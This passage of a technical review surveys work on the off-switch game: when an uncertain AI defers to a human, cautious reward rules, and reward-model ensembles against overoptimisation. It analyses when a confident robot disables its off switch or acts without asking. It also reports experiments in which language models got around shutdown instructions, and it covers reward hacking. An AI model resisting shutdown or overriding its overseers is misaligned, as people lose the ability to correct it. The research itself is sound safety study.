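Halving σ from 2 to 1 divides the incentive Δ by about five. Halving it from 0.5 to 0.25 divides Δ by more than 2,000, because the bad cases then lie far out in the tail, where they are both rare and mild. Raising μ with σ fixed also shrinks Δ. If μ is negative, the robot compares waiting with switching itself off, and by symmetry Δ is the same as for a positive μ of the same size.

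At σ = 0.25 the robot still strictly prefers to wait, as the theorem implies. But if waiting reduced its payoff by even a hundred-thousandth of a point, it would act without asking.

### What a certain robot does

When σ reaches zero the robot has a point estimate. Suppose it is certain that the action is worth u. The definition of Δ becomes π(u) · u − max{u, 0}, which gives

Δ = −u · (1 − π(u)) if u ≥ 0,
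Δ = u · π(u) if u < 0.

(The published paper appears to print these two expressions with their conditions swapped. As printed, they would make Δ zero or positive for every kind of human, which contradicts the result they are meant to support.)

If the human never errs, both expressions are zero, so the robot has no preference between waiting and disabling the switch. If she errs at all, Δ is negative. For example, a robot that is certain its action is worth 10 points, and whose owner would wrongly stop it one time in five, expects to lose 2 points by leaving the switch enabled.

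Sometimes that is the right attitude. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, since the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler can't tell whether anything is wrong. But a car that was wrongly certain would reason the same way about a competent adult, because its calculation doesn't distinguish a confused passenger from one who has noticed a mistake that the car has ruled out.

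Between the toddler and the perfect judge is the noisily rational human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. For a normally distributed belief, the paper proves that

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ is the slope of π, which measures how much more likely she is to approve an action as its value to her increases. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if her interventions were unrelated to U. The first term is the gain it expects from her responding to U. This gain is proportional to the variance of the robot's belief about U, so it is zero when the robot is certain. If she were on average more likely to stop better actions, the first term would be negative and the robot would never wait for her decision.

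Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how uncertain a robot should be by simulating a population of customers, each of whom gave the robot a noisy signal of what they wanted, and varying how much uncertainty the robot kept afterward. The customers did best when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Beyond that point, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

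### Which human mistakes matter

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removes the bell curve and the particular noise model, which are conveniences. A person with only two options can err only by choosing the worse one, so the paper represents a fallible human as a perfectly rational player whose utility function is sometimes inverted.

Five numbers then settle what the robot does. They are the probability that the action is good, its average worth if it is good, its average worth if it is bad, and the human's probability of deciding correctly in each case. Let n be the chance that she wrongly refuses a good action and y the chance that she wrongly approves a bad one. Waiting is worth G(1 − n) − Ly, and it beats acting at once when

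L(1 − y) > Gn.

The left side is the harm Alice would prevent, and the right side is the benefit she would block. For the hotel worth between −10 and 90, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so a given rate of wrong refusals loses 81 times as much value as the same rate of wrong approvals. Rob could still defer to Alice if she approved nearly every bad hotel, provided she never refused a good one.

Neth uses this example to show how little error it takes to stop Rob from deferring. The line might be bad, so that "yes" sometimes sounds like "no". Alice might be lying, or deceiving herself about what she wants. Suppose her signal is misleading with probability ε, whichever hotel she prefers. Asking is then worth

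40.5(1 − ε) − 0.5ε = 40.5 − 41ε,

while booking at once is still worth 40. Rob does better by not asking once ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. In Russell's original example, where Rob knows much less, the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε against 10, and Rob keeps asking until the error rate reaches 31%. At the bottom of the table above, where σ is 0.25, one misleading signal in about 560,000 is enough.

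These thresholds assume that Alice is as likely to misreport a hotel she would love as one she barely cares about. That is reasonable if the errors come from a bad connection, but less so if they come from a person, who is more likely to make mistakes when the options are close in value. With the same belief about the hotel, a noisily rational Alice could give the wrong answer about 8% of the time before asking her stopped being worthwhile, because few of her mistakes would involve a hotel worth 50 or 80 to her. A robot's willingness to defer therefore depends on which mistakes it expects people to make, as well as how many.

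The example also shows that deferring to Alice is different from learning from her. Good's theorem implies that Rob is always willing to hear Alice's answer if asking has no drawback. But suppose ε is 2% and Alice says no. Rob still thinks there is a 16% chance that she wants the hotel, and since she would like a good hotel much more than she would dislike a bad one, booking is still worth about 2.8 points on average. Rob would therefore listen to her and book anyway, whereas deferring means giving up the option to book after she says no. This difference doesn't appear in the original game, because a rational Alice refuses only when the booking is bad for her, so Rob has no reason to overrule her.

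One reply is that Rob is right to go ahead, because a sensible person with good reason to trust their own judgement over a crackly phone line would do the same. Neth accepts that this can be reasonable when Rob's prior is reasonable, but points out that the game was meant to spare designers from having to specify people's preferences correctly. If deference depends on the robot's prior, designers have to specify a suitable prior instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth borrows an example from Russell in which a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident in the plan and slightly doubts the quality of people's answers, it may carry out the plan without asking.

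Designers could instead build the robot to assume that people never send misleading signals. Neth thinks such a robot would be badly handicapped at any task that requires an accurate model of people, such as playing the board game Diplomacy, where bluffing is routine.

### Agents that may not want to know

Neth argues separately that some AIs would not value learning about human preferences at all. Good's theorem covers agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule, but designers might want a different kind of agent. Many people give extra weight to the worst outcome, and an assistant that did the same would sometimes turn down free information because it might be misled. An agent that uses ranges of probabilities instead of single figures can also turn down information.

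The requirement that an agent be certain it will update correctly is hard to meet. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real system can only approximate it. An advanced AI would presumably also realise that it is a physical machine whose updating could go wrong. Neth argues that if an agent gives any probability to updating incorrectly, then in some situation it does best to refuse information.

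Showing that an AI would fail to defer in some situation is a weak conclusion on its own, since the situation might never arise. Neth answers that a single failure could be irreversible, and that nobody has given a good reason to think failures would be rare, given how often people send misleading signals. The second answer seems stronger for misleading signals than for faulty updating, where Neth has shown that exceptions exist but not how common they are.

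Neth concludes that strong assumptions can prove deference, but only for agents that may be nothing like the ones people build, while weak assumptions cover more agents but prove very little. This is a serious objection to calling the result a guarantee, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that uncertainty makes a machine easier to correct. Neth remains sympathetic to the broad idea of teaching machines what we want as we go along.

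### When the robot knows something the human does not

Alice may answer clearly and honestly and still be wrong, because Rob has seen something she hasn't. The original game rules this out by assuming the human knows what the action is worth to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. The human and the AI each see only part of the situation, and the AI chooses between acting, waiting and shutting down, as before.

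In the paper's main example, a woman asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to be of a legacy or a modern type, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
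|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its request. Her best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. A request then means that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest that any pair of policies can achieve. So even an assistant that has exactly her goals, and knows that she is perfectly rational, acts without asking her half the time.

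The obvious remedy is to let the AI tell the human what it has seen. Garber and colleagues show that if the AI can report everything, there is a best pair of policies in which it always defers. The same is true when the AI knows nothing that the human doesn't. But if the AI can send only limited messages, a larger set of possible messages can lead it to defer less. Making the AI less informed or the human better informed can have the same effect.

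One variant has three versions of the operating system. If the woman can see only whether hers is a version 1 or a version 2, the assistant does best by asking every time, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the full version number, always asking would yield 7/6, but the pair can get 4/3 if the assistant runs one type of code without asking. Her extra knowledge makes new combinations of decisions possible, and the best of these involves less asking here but more in other examples.

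These odd effects arise partly because the human draws inferences from the AI's decision to ask, which real people may not do reliably. The researchers therefore also studied a human who makes no such inferences. The same effects remain, but giving this human more information can now lower the payoff for both players, so the AI could have a reason to keep her less informed.

The AI bypasses the human only when doing so raises her expected payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a problem, because the payoff in the model may be only the part of her preferences that a simple function can express. If she also cares about things the function leaves out, including being consulted, an AI that maximises it may serve her badly. They leave open how often situations like their examples occur in practice. Their model also attaches no penalty to human feedback and lasts for a single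 round.

### Learning from a record of choices

In all these versions the robot starts with a belief about what the human wants. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), it learns that belief from data. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message, and the other acts on it. Here the human's message is a list of her choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot uses the list to form a distribution over her utility function. It then considers a new recipe and decides whether to cook it, keep to the usual one or let her choose.

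Benavoli and colleagues find Wängberg and colleagues' human artificial, since nobody sets out to minimise her own utility. They use a version of the noisily rational human instead. Their results agree with those of the original game:

| | Human never errs | Human sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is certain | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is never best |
| Robot is uncertain | Deferring is always best | It depends on the robot's doubt and her error rate |

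They also show that the human generally does best by reporting her choices honestly, because the robot is trying to maximise her payoff and needs accurate information to do so. They set aside a special case in which she foresees her own later mistake. The result removes one of Neth's reasons for expecting misleading signals, which is that people might send them strategically, at least for people who understand that the robot is trying to help them.

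Adding a penalty for messages breaks the tie in the top left of the table. A robot with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a human who never errs, just as a painting robot with no doubts would never pay for the phone call. The researchers advise people who want to keep their off switch not to penalise the robot for asking.

They tested the model on 1,000 randomly generated utility functions, giving the robot 30 noisy choices each time. In one condition the robot kept only the most probable utility function. In three others it approximated the full distribution, using methods that ranged from little computation to a lot. The robot with a point estimate never deferred. The theorem implies this result when the human makes errors, so it is better evidence that the program worked than that the theorem is true. The robot made similar decisions in the other three conditions, which is more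 informative because it suggests that a rough measure of uncertainty can preserve most of the incentive to defer. The experiment also shows that a programmer's choice of algorithm can remove a robot's uncertainty even when the data still leave plenty of room for it.

### Options a person cannot rank

Some choices are hard because the options are good in different ways. A shop manager deciding on a refund may care about both the money and the shop's returns policy, and have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. In a longer paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the same researchers model such a person as having two utility functions. When she has to choose between options she can't rank, she weighs the two functions slightly differently each time and sometimes reverses her decision.

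A robot that assumes a person has a single utility function interprets these reversals as mistakes. Even a perfectly rational person therefore falls into the right-hand column of the table, and a robot with a point estimate stops deferring to her. The researchers consider this a flaw in how companies usually collect preference data for language models, because the people who compare two answers generally have to pick one.

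Their remedy is to let people say that they can't compare the options, and to have the robot learn several utility functions. If the human is rational, no alternative is then strictly better than deferring. This is weaker than the original theorem, in which deferring was the single best move for an uncertain robot. When options are incomparable, there may also be no strictly better alternative to acting at once, so the model doesn't require the robot to prefer asking. The researchers expect it to defer more often in practice, since two utility functions are harder to estimate than one.

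Benavoli and colleagues also propose a way to secure shutdown that does not rely on uncertainty. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got around a shutdown instruction to finish their tasks. A designer could try to prevent this by adding a bonus to the robot's utility for complying. The bonus would have to exceed anything the robot could gain by carrying on, and with enough tasks left, any fixed bonus would be too small. An infinite bonus would outweigh the tasks completely, so the robot could no longer tell good work from bad.

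They suggest ranking outcomes on two levels instead. The robot first compares outcomes by whether it complied with the shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. No amount of success at the task can then make up for ignoring the instruction, which is what "non-Archimedean" means in the title. They would build this ranking in from the start, because a robot would have difficulty learning it from examples of people's preferences. The robot would comply even if it were certain of what its owner wanted, because its reason to comply doesn't depend on learning anything from her instruction. The ranking works best for an order as clear as "shut down". The researchers point out that a robot that gave "do not kill" the same strict priority might refuse to drive to a café for coffee, because every car journey carries some risk of a fatal accident.

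## Choosing cautious actions when several rewards are possible

Asking and deferring both depend on a person who can answer in time. When nobody can, an agent that maximises expected reward chooses actions using only the mean of the possible rewards, so a designer who wants the agent's uncertainty to affect its choices has to give it a different decision rule.

### Rules that look at the spread

Suppose the painting robot is now 80% sure that its owner loves blue and hates green, and it still can't phone her. Blue is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points on average, while beige is still worth 2. An expected-reward maximiser paints the room blue, despite a 20% chance that she hates it.

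A robot using worst-case choice scores each colour by its lowest value under any candidate reward function, then picks the colour with the highest score. Blue scores −10 because the robot hasn't ruled out that she hates it.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward over the worst share of cases, with the share chosen by the designer. If that share is a quarter, the worst cases for blue are the 20% in which the owner hates it and another 5% in which the owner loves it. The average is (0.20 × −10 + 0.05 × 10)/0.25 = −6.

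A penalty on disagreement scores each option by its mean reward minus a multiple of the variance, which measures how much the candidate reward functions differ about that option. Blue has a mean of 6 and a variance of 64, so with a multiplier of 0.1 it scores 6 − 6.4 = −0.4.

| Rule | Blue | Green | Beige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 6 | −6 | 2 |
| Worst case | −10 | −10 | 2 |
| CVaR, worst quarter | −6 | −10 | 2 |
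| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | −0.4 | −12.4 | 2 |

All three cautious rules choose beige. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the worst case and the variance penalty from a single formula:

score = −τ · log E[ exp(−R/τ) ]

One way to understand this formula is to imagine an adversary who can shift the robot's probabilities to make an option look bad, but is penalized for moving them away from what the robot believes. τ sets the size of the penalty. When τ is very large, the probabilities stay almost where they were and the score is essentially the mean. As τ approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and the score approaches the worst case. For blue, the score is 5.7 at τ = 100, 1.8 at τ = 10 and −8.4 at τ = 1. If the robot's belief about an option's reward is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes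 μ − σ²/(2τ), which is the variance penalty.

The robot's belief about blue has only two possible values, unlike a bell curve, so the short version can mislead. At τ = 1 it gives 6 − 32 = −26, far below the worst possible outcome. Hahami and colleagues also show that flipping the signs in the formula gives a rule that raises the score of uncertain options. A machine with a distribution over rewards is therefore cautious only if its designer chooses a cautious rule.

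### What expected reward already covers

Some of the caution people want from a machine needs none of these rules, because correct expected-reward maximisation supplies it.

One problem is the optimiser's curse, the tendency to overestimate the top-scoring option. Suppose the robot rates ten unfamiliar colours that are all worth 0, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 7.7 on average, so the robot will usually pass over beige for a colour that is worth less. With a hundred colours, the highest rating would average about 12.5, so considering more options makes the overestimate larger.

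The remedy is to discount each rating according to how unreliable it is. Suppose the true worth of colours varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 5. Bayes' rule then halves a rating whose error also has a standard deviation of 5, and cuts a rating to a fifth if its error has a standard deviation of 10. A familiar colour rated 8 is then worth 4 on average, and an exotic one rated 12 is worth only 2.4, so the robot picks the familiar colour even though it is not risk-averse. A robot that averages over a sound posterior makes this correction automatically, while one that uses a point estimate fitted to the ratings doesn't. In practice, it is hard to know which ratings have the larger errors.

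Expected-reward maximisation also covers the value of information, provided that the robot's plans allow for what it may learn later.

Deliberate risk aversion is different, because a designer has to add it, and there is a reasonable case against doing so. Maximising the mean reward was enough to make the robot refuse to serve the nut dish, because the possible loss was so large. If the probabilities and the sizes of the losses are right, penalising the spread as well can only lower the expected reward. But they may be wrong, and a designer may want risk aversion as a margin of safety.

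### A written reward as evidence

The original method for this kind of caution addressed a problem with hand-written rewards. Suppose a designer tests her robot on lawns and dirt paths, writes a reward that works well there, and never thinks about lava. When the robot encounters lava, the reward gives the lava an arbitrary score, perhaps zero, and the robot drives into it.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the setting she had in mind. They assume that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would like in training. Let r̃ be the written reward and r* the true one. Then

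P(r̃ | r*) ∝ exp( b · E[ r*(route) ] ),

where the average runs over the routes that a robot following r̃ would take in the training setting, and b measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to turn this into a posterior over r*. Two reward functions that differ only in their score for lava lead to the same routes on a map without lava, so the written reward can't tell them apart. The robot therefore becomes fairly sure about grass and dirt but stays as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

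Despite that uncertainty, the robot can still enter the lava if it maximises expected reward. Suppose a shortcut across one lava cell saves 4 points' worth of travel, and the robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or 10. The mean is 0, so the shortcut has an expected gain of 4 points and the robot takes it. If the robot instead plans for the worst case, the shortcut is worth −6 and the robot goes round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning for this reason, applying it to a sample of reward functions drawn from the posterior.

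"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in simulated grid worlds. The training maps contained only dirt, grass and a target, and the test maps were 5% lava. In one version, lava registered as the target on one of the robot's sensors and as grass on another, and the cautious robot went to the target that registered as a target on both. In a harder version, the robot received only 50 numbers for each cell, with no terrain labels. The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. Both did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into one of the three known terrains, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

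These worlds are small and artificial, and the method has to solve a planning problem repeatedly to work out what the designer meant. It also depends on the true reward, or something close to it, being among the candidates.

### Cautious compared with what

Cautious rules have a less obvious problem, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss in an appendix. Adding a constant to one candidate reward can change the robot's choice, even though it doesn't change the owner's preferences under that reward. Suppose someone adds 20 points to every colour under reward B. An expected-reward maximiser makes the same choice as before. But blue is now worth 10 under both A and B, while beige is worth 2 under A and 22 under B, so the worst-case robot switches from painting the room beige to painting it blue.

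A reward function's zero point is usually arbitrary, so the designer has to choose a baseline for comparing options. If she sets the robot's starting position to zero under every candidate reward function, a robot that is very uncertain about the reward will tend to stay where it is. If she sets the average behaviour from training to zero, it will tend to behave as it did in training. The second choice worked best in the lava worlds, but the researchers suspect that the right choice depends on the situation.

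Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, found that comparing a cautious robot's score with the demonstrator's can reverse what the robot does. Their robot watched someone cross a grid using only white cells, then had to plan a route from a corner where a shortcut ran through red ones. When it maximised its score in the worst 5% of cases, it took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and the long way round crossed many of them. When it compared its score with the demonstrator's, it avoided red cells because the demonstrator had never entered one.

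Brown and colleagues' main contribution was a way to buy caution by degrees. Their method maximises

t · E[value] + (1 − t) · CVaR[value],

where t runs from 0 for pure caution to 1 for pure expected reward. A standard type of optimisation, linear programming, finds the best policy efficiently. They tried it on a factory whose machines wear out. Replacing parts is expensive, while doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of causing very costly damage, and this chance grows as the machine ages. With t at 1, the policy never replaced anything. With t at 0, it always replaced parts on the oldest machines and sometimes on younger ones. Settings in between gave up a little expected reward for a large improvement in the worst cases. In this factory the cautious choice is to act, so a designer who equates caution with doing nothing would get it wrong.

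### Reward models that disagree

Developers of language models run into the optimiser's curse whenever they optimise against a reward model. The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. As n grows, the chosen answer is more likely to be one whose score is too high. The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning, where the answers improve at first and then get worse while the reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

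Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried cautious rules as a remedy. They trained an ensemble of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then combined the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judges, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of its preference labels to imitate the disagreement among real raters.

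In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles did up to about 30% better than a single reward model with clean labels and up to about 75% better with flipped ones. Overoptimisation did not occur with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did with the plain mean when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules avoided overoptimisation only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

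Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using preference data from people. They pretrained five language models from scratch, differing only in the random seed, and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores often differed on answers that another model produced when optimised against one of them. Ensembles helped, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs. On a summarisation task, sampled summaries chosen by an ensemble of this kind beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model.

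The ensembles failed where all their members made the same mistake. After training for helpfulness, about half the assistant's answers were lists, compared with only about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Models trained to write higher-quality summaries doubled their length, and models trained for factual accuracy left numbers out. If five reward models all give a padded summary 9 points, the mean and minimum are both 9 and the variance is 0, so no rule based on disagreement can detect the error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes the language model towards unfamiliar answers, where the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

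### What recent work has measured

The most detailed recent measurements come from Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. Their method multiplies the drift penalty by the variance of the reward estimate and leaves the reward itself unchanged, so the language model has to stay close to its starting point only where the estimate is unreliable. For each of seven combinations of language model and reward source, they trained 80 models this way and 80 with an ordinary drift penalty.

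In the best-documented case, the researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with an ensemble of ten reward models and scored the results with a separate, larger reward model. The share of runs that ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%, and average reward didn't change significantly. Across all seven combinations, the variance of the outcomes fell by a factor of 2.5 to 9. The smallest reduction in the risk of ending up worse was from 48% to 41%.

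In the other six combinations, a language model gave each answer a range of scores, and the researchers took the midpoint as the true reward, so the test could not detect a judge that consistently misread people. As the researchers write the two objectives, the new drift penalty is also stronger than the ordinary one wherever the variance is above 1, so some of the extra steadiness may come from the models drifting less.

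Other designs try to catch the errors that ensemble members share. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose internal features lie far from those of the starting model's own answers. This penalty can apply even when every reward model would agree, which is when Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles miss errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives each score a calibrated range and adjusts each answer's influence on training according to its score's reliability. It ranked the reliability of scores better than rival methods on three preference datasets, but it mostly tested the reward model itself and left broader tests in live training to future work.

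A recurring problem is that a full ensemble multiplies the computation needed to train and run the reward model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three output layers and found that it performed about as well as three separate models, with a third as many passes through the training data. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of small add-on modules resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers. Both methods save computation by sharing one pretrained model, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensemble members with the same pretraining were the least diverse.

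Variance estimates from small ensembles are also unreliable. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five reward models, the typical error is about 71%. They add that ordinary reward-model training treats a preference held with 51% confidence the same as one held with 99%, so the spread between models may not reflect real doubt. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether its formula improves training. It cites a different use of uncertainty by Xu and colleagues (2026), who send hard cases to a stronger language model for judgement. This makes asking an option again, at least when a better judge is available.

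### What caution costs, and how it fades

The drawback of caution is clearest for the worst-case robot. At 99% confidence in A, painting the room blue is worth 9.8 points on average, but the robot still paints it beige for 2. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids lava because it has never seen any will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expected that robots would need to go back to the designer with questions.

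Milder rules cost less because they give way sooner. As the painting robot becomes more confident in A, it switches from beige to blue at these points:

| Rule | Confidence at which the robot paints the room blue |
|---|---|
| Expected reward | 60% |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | about 85% |
| CVaR, worst quarter | 90% |
| Worst case | only once it has ruled out B |

The variance penalty shrinks because it is proportional to the variance, and the effect of CVaR shrinks because the bad cases make up less and less of the worst quarter. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the same change in a robot that learns from demonstrations. The robot copies the demonstrator where it is unsure of the reward, but acts on its own beliefs and tries to do better where it is confident.

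A real system can rarely check every candidate reward function, so worst-case choice may not be the exception it appears to be. If the painting robot takes the worst of 20 reward functions drawn from its posterior, then at 99% confidence the sample will not include B about 82% of the time, and the robot will paint the room blue. In the lava worlds, taking the worst case separately for each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route. The researchers say this is because a single sampled reward function rarely contains the worst case for every terrain at once.

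A variance penalty can also stop affecting the robot's choices while the robot is still very unsure. If every option has the same variance, the penalty lowers every score equally and the ranking stays as it was under the mean, so the robot acts as if it had only a point estimate. Banerjee and colleagues saw something similar when they narrowed the range of possible scores, which made the uncertainty more even across answers. The advantage of their method, measured as the ratio of the two variances, fell from about 4.5 to 1.8. Narrower ranges also weaken their drift penalty, so the more even uncertainty may not fully explain the drop.

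## How learning narrows the uncertainty

Each choice a robot sees a person make can reduce its uncertainty about what she wants. With only two candidate reward functions, calculating how fast this happens takes a few lines of arithmetic.

### Counting the evidence

In a simpler version of the coffee example, coffee is worth 1 point more to the owner than tea under reward function A, and 1 point less under B. A is true, but the robot starts with even odds on the two. With the noise parameter β at 1, the owner picks the drink she prefers e/(e + 1) of the time, or about 73%.

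Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on A by how much more likely A makes her choice than B does. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log[ P(choice | A) / P(choice | B) ]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. Each coffee adds log(0.731/0.269) = 1 nat, and each tea takes 1 away. She picks coffee 73.1% of the time, so the average gain per choice is

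0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462 nats.

To be 95% sure of A, the robot needs odds of 19 to 1, which is 2.94 nats. At 0.462 nats per choice, that takes 6 or 7 choices. To be 99.9% sure, it needs 6.91 nats, or about 15 choices.

These are averages, and a run of teas can lower the robot's confidence in A. After 15 choices, there is still an 8% chance that the robot is less than 95% sure of A, and about a 3% chance that it assigns B a higher probability than A.

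Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, prove a general version of this result for a seller with two theories of what customers will pay. If the two theories' predictions always differ by at least δ, the seller gains at least 2δ² nats per customer on average, and the probability it assigns to the false theory shrinks exponentially. In the coffee example δ is 0.462, so the guaranteed gain is 0.427 nats, slightly below the true figure.

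The gain is much smaller when the options are close in value. If coffee and tea differed by only 0.1 points, she would pick her favourite 52.5% of the time. Each choice would add 0.005 nats, and the robot would need about 590 choices to become 95% sure.

### When the value is a matter of degree

The robot in the off-switch game has a whole range of candidates for U, the value of its proposed action. Suppose its belief about U starts as a bell curve with variance 4, and each observation is the true value plus random noise, also with variance 4. The reciprocals of the variances add up, so after n observations

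1/σ² = 1/4 + n/4, or σ² = 4/(n + 1).

The standard deviation σ therefore starts at 2 and falls to 1 after 3 observations, 0.5 after 15 and 0.25 after 63. If the mean stays at 1 and the human never errs, the incentive to defer, Δ, falls from 0.40 to 0.000002 over those 63 observations.

Halving σ takes about four times as much data. How fast Δ falls also depends on the mean. If the mean were 0, the robot couldn't tell whether the action was better than doing nothing, and Δ would still be 0.10 after 63 observations. The incentive to defer lasts longest for actions that look neither good nor bad on average.

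With a noisily rational human, the robot stops deferring after a definite number of observations. For a positive mean μ, it prefers to wait only while

σ² > 2βμ.

Letting the human stop actions helps, on average, only if 1/β is greater than 2μ/σ². This follows from comparing an action worth x with one worth −x, where x is positive. Under the robot's bell curve, the good action is exp(2μx/σ²) times as likely as the bad one, while the human is exp(x/β) times as likely to stop the bad action as the good one. Stopping the bad action avoids a loss of x and stopping the good one gives up a gain of x, so stopping helps only if the second ratio is greater than the first.

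If β is 0.1, the human would wrongly refuse an action worth 1 point only about once in 22,000 times. If the robot's mean estimate of the action's value is 1, waiting and acting are equally good after 19 observations, and the robot acts without waiting from the twentieth onwards. If β is 0.5, it stops waiting from the fourth observation.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated a similar decline over many rounds. In each round a person orders one of ten actions, and the robot either obeys or does what it thinks she would prefer. The robot knows ten features of each action but has to learn from her orders how much she cares about each feature. As it learned, it obeyed less often, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. The researchers prove that any robot whose estimate converges on the truth eventually obeys only those orders.

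"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best robot always obeys a person who never errs. So obedience falls during learning only because the robot learns to recognise the person's mistakes. A person who makes more mistakes slows the robot's learning, because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants, but the robot eventually gains more by overruling her.

### Two general theorems

The coffee example is a case of a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. Suppose the true reward function is a random draw from the AI's prior, the observations it leads to are independent and all generated by the same rule, and no two reward functions produce observations with the same probabilities. Then, with probability 1, the posterior concentrates on the truth, meaning that the probability the AI assigns to any neighbourhood of the true reward function, however small, approaches 1 as observations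 accumulate.

*A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof in two main steps. A Bayesian's expected future belief always equals its present one, because if it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it should be more confident now. Mathematicians call such a sequence of beliefs a martingale, and a martingale that stays within bounds must converge. From endless observations, the Bayesian would also learn how often each kind occurs, and only one reward function fits those frequencies, so its belief settles on that function.

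The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because "with probability 1" means probability under the AI's own prior. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the example of an agent that is certain from the start that a quantity is zero. The theorem holds for this agent, even though the agent can never learn any other value. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) notes that the theorem also doesn't identify the true values for which learning could fail.

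The problem is easy to avoid when the list of candidates is finite. The exceptions have a total prior probability of zero, so no candidate to which the AI gives positive weight can be one of them. Miller shows that a prior spread over every value of a finite set of parameters is nearly as safe. With infinitely many parameters, though, there can be very many exceptions, even under a prior that looks sensible. A reward function that covered every possible situation could well need infinitely many parameters.

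Doob's theorem also has a consequence for the off switch. As *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) states the theorem, the variance of any quantity that depends on the unknown parameter shrinks to zero, provided it was finite to begin with. The value of an action is such a quantity. When the human never errs, the robot's incentive to let the human switch it off, Δ, equals (E|U| − |μ|)/2. This can't exceed σ/2 whatever the shape of the robot's belief, so Δ goes to zero if σ does.

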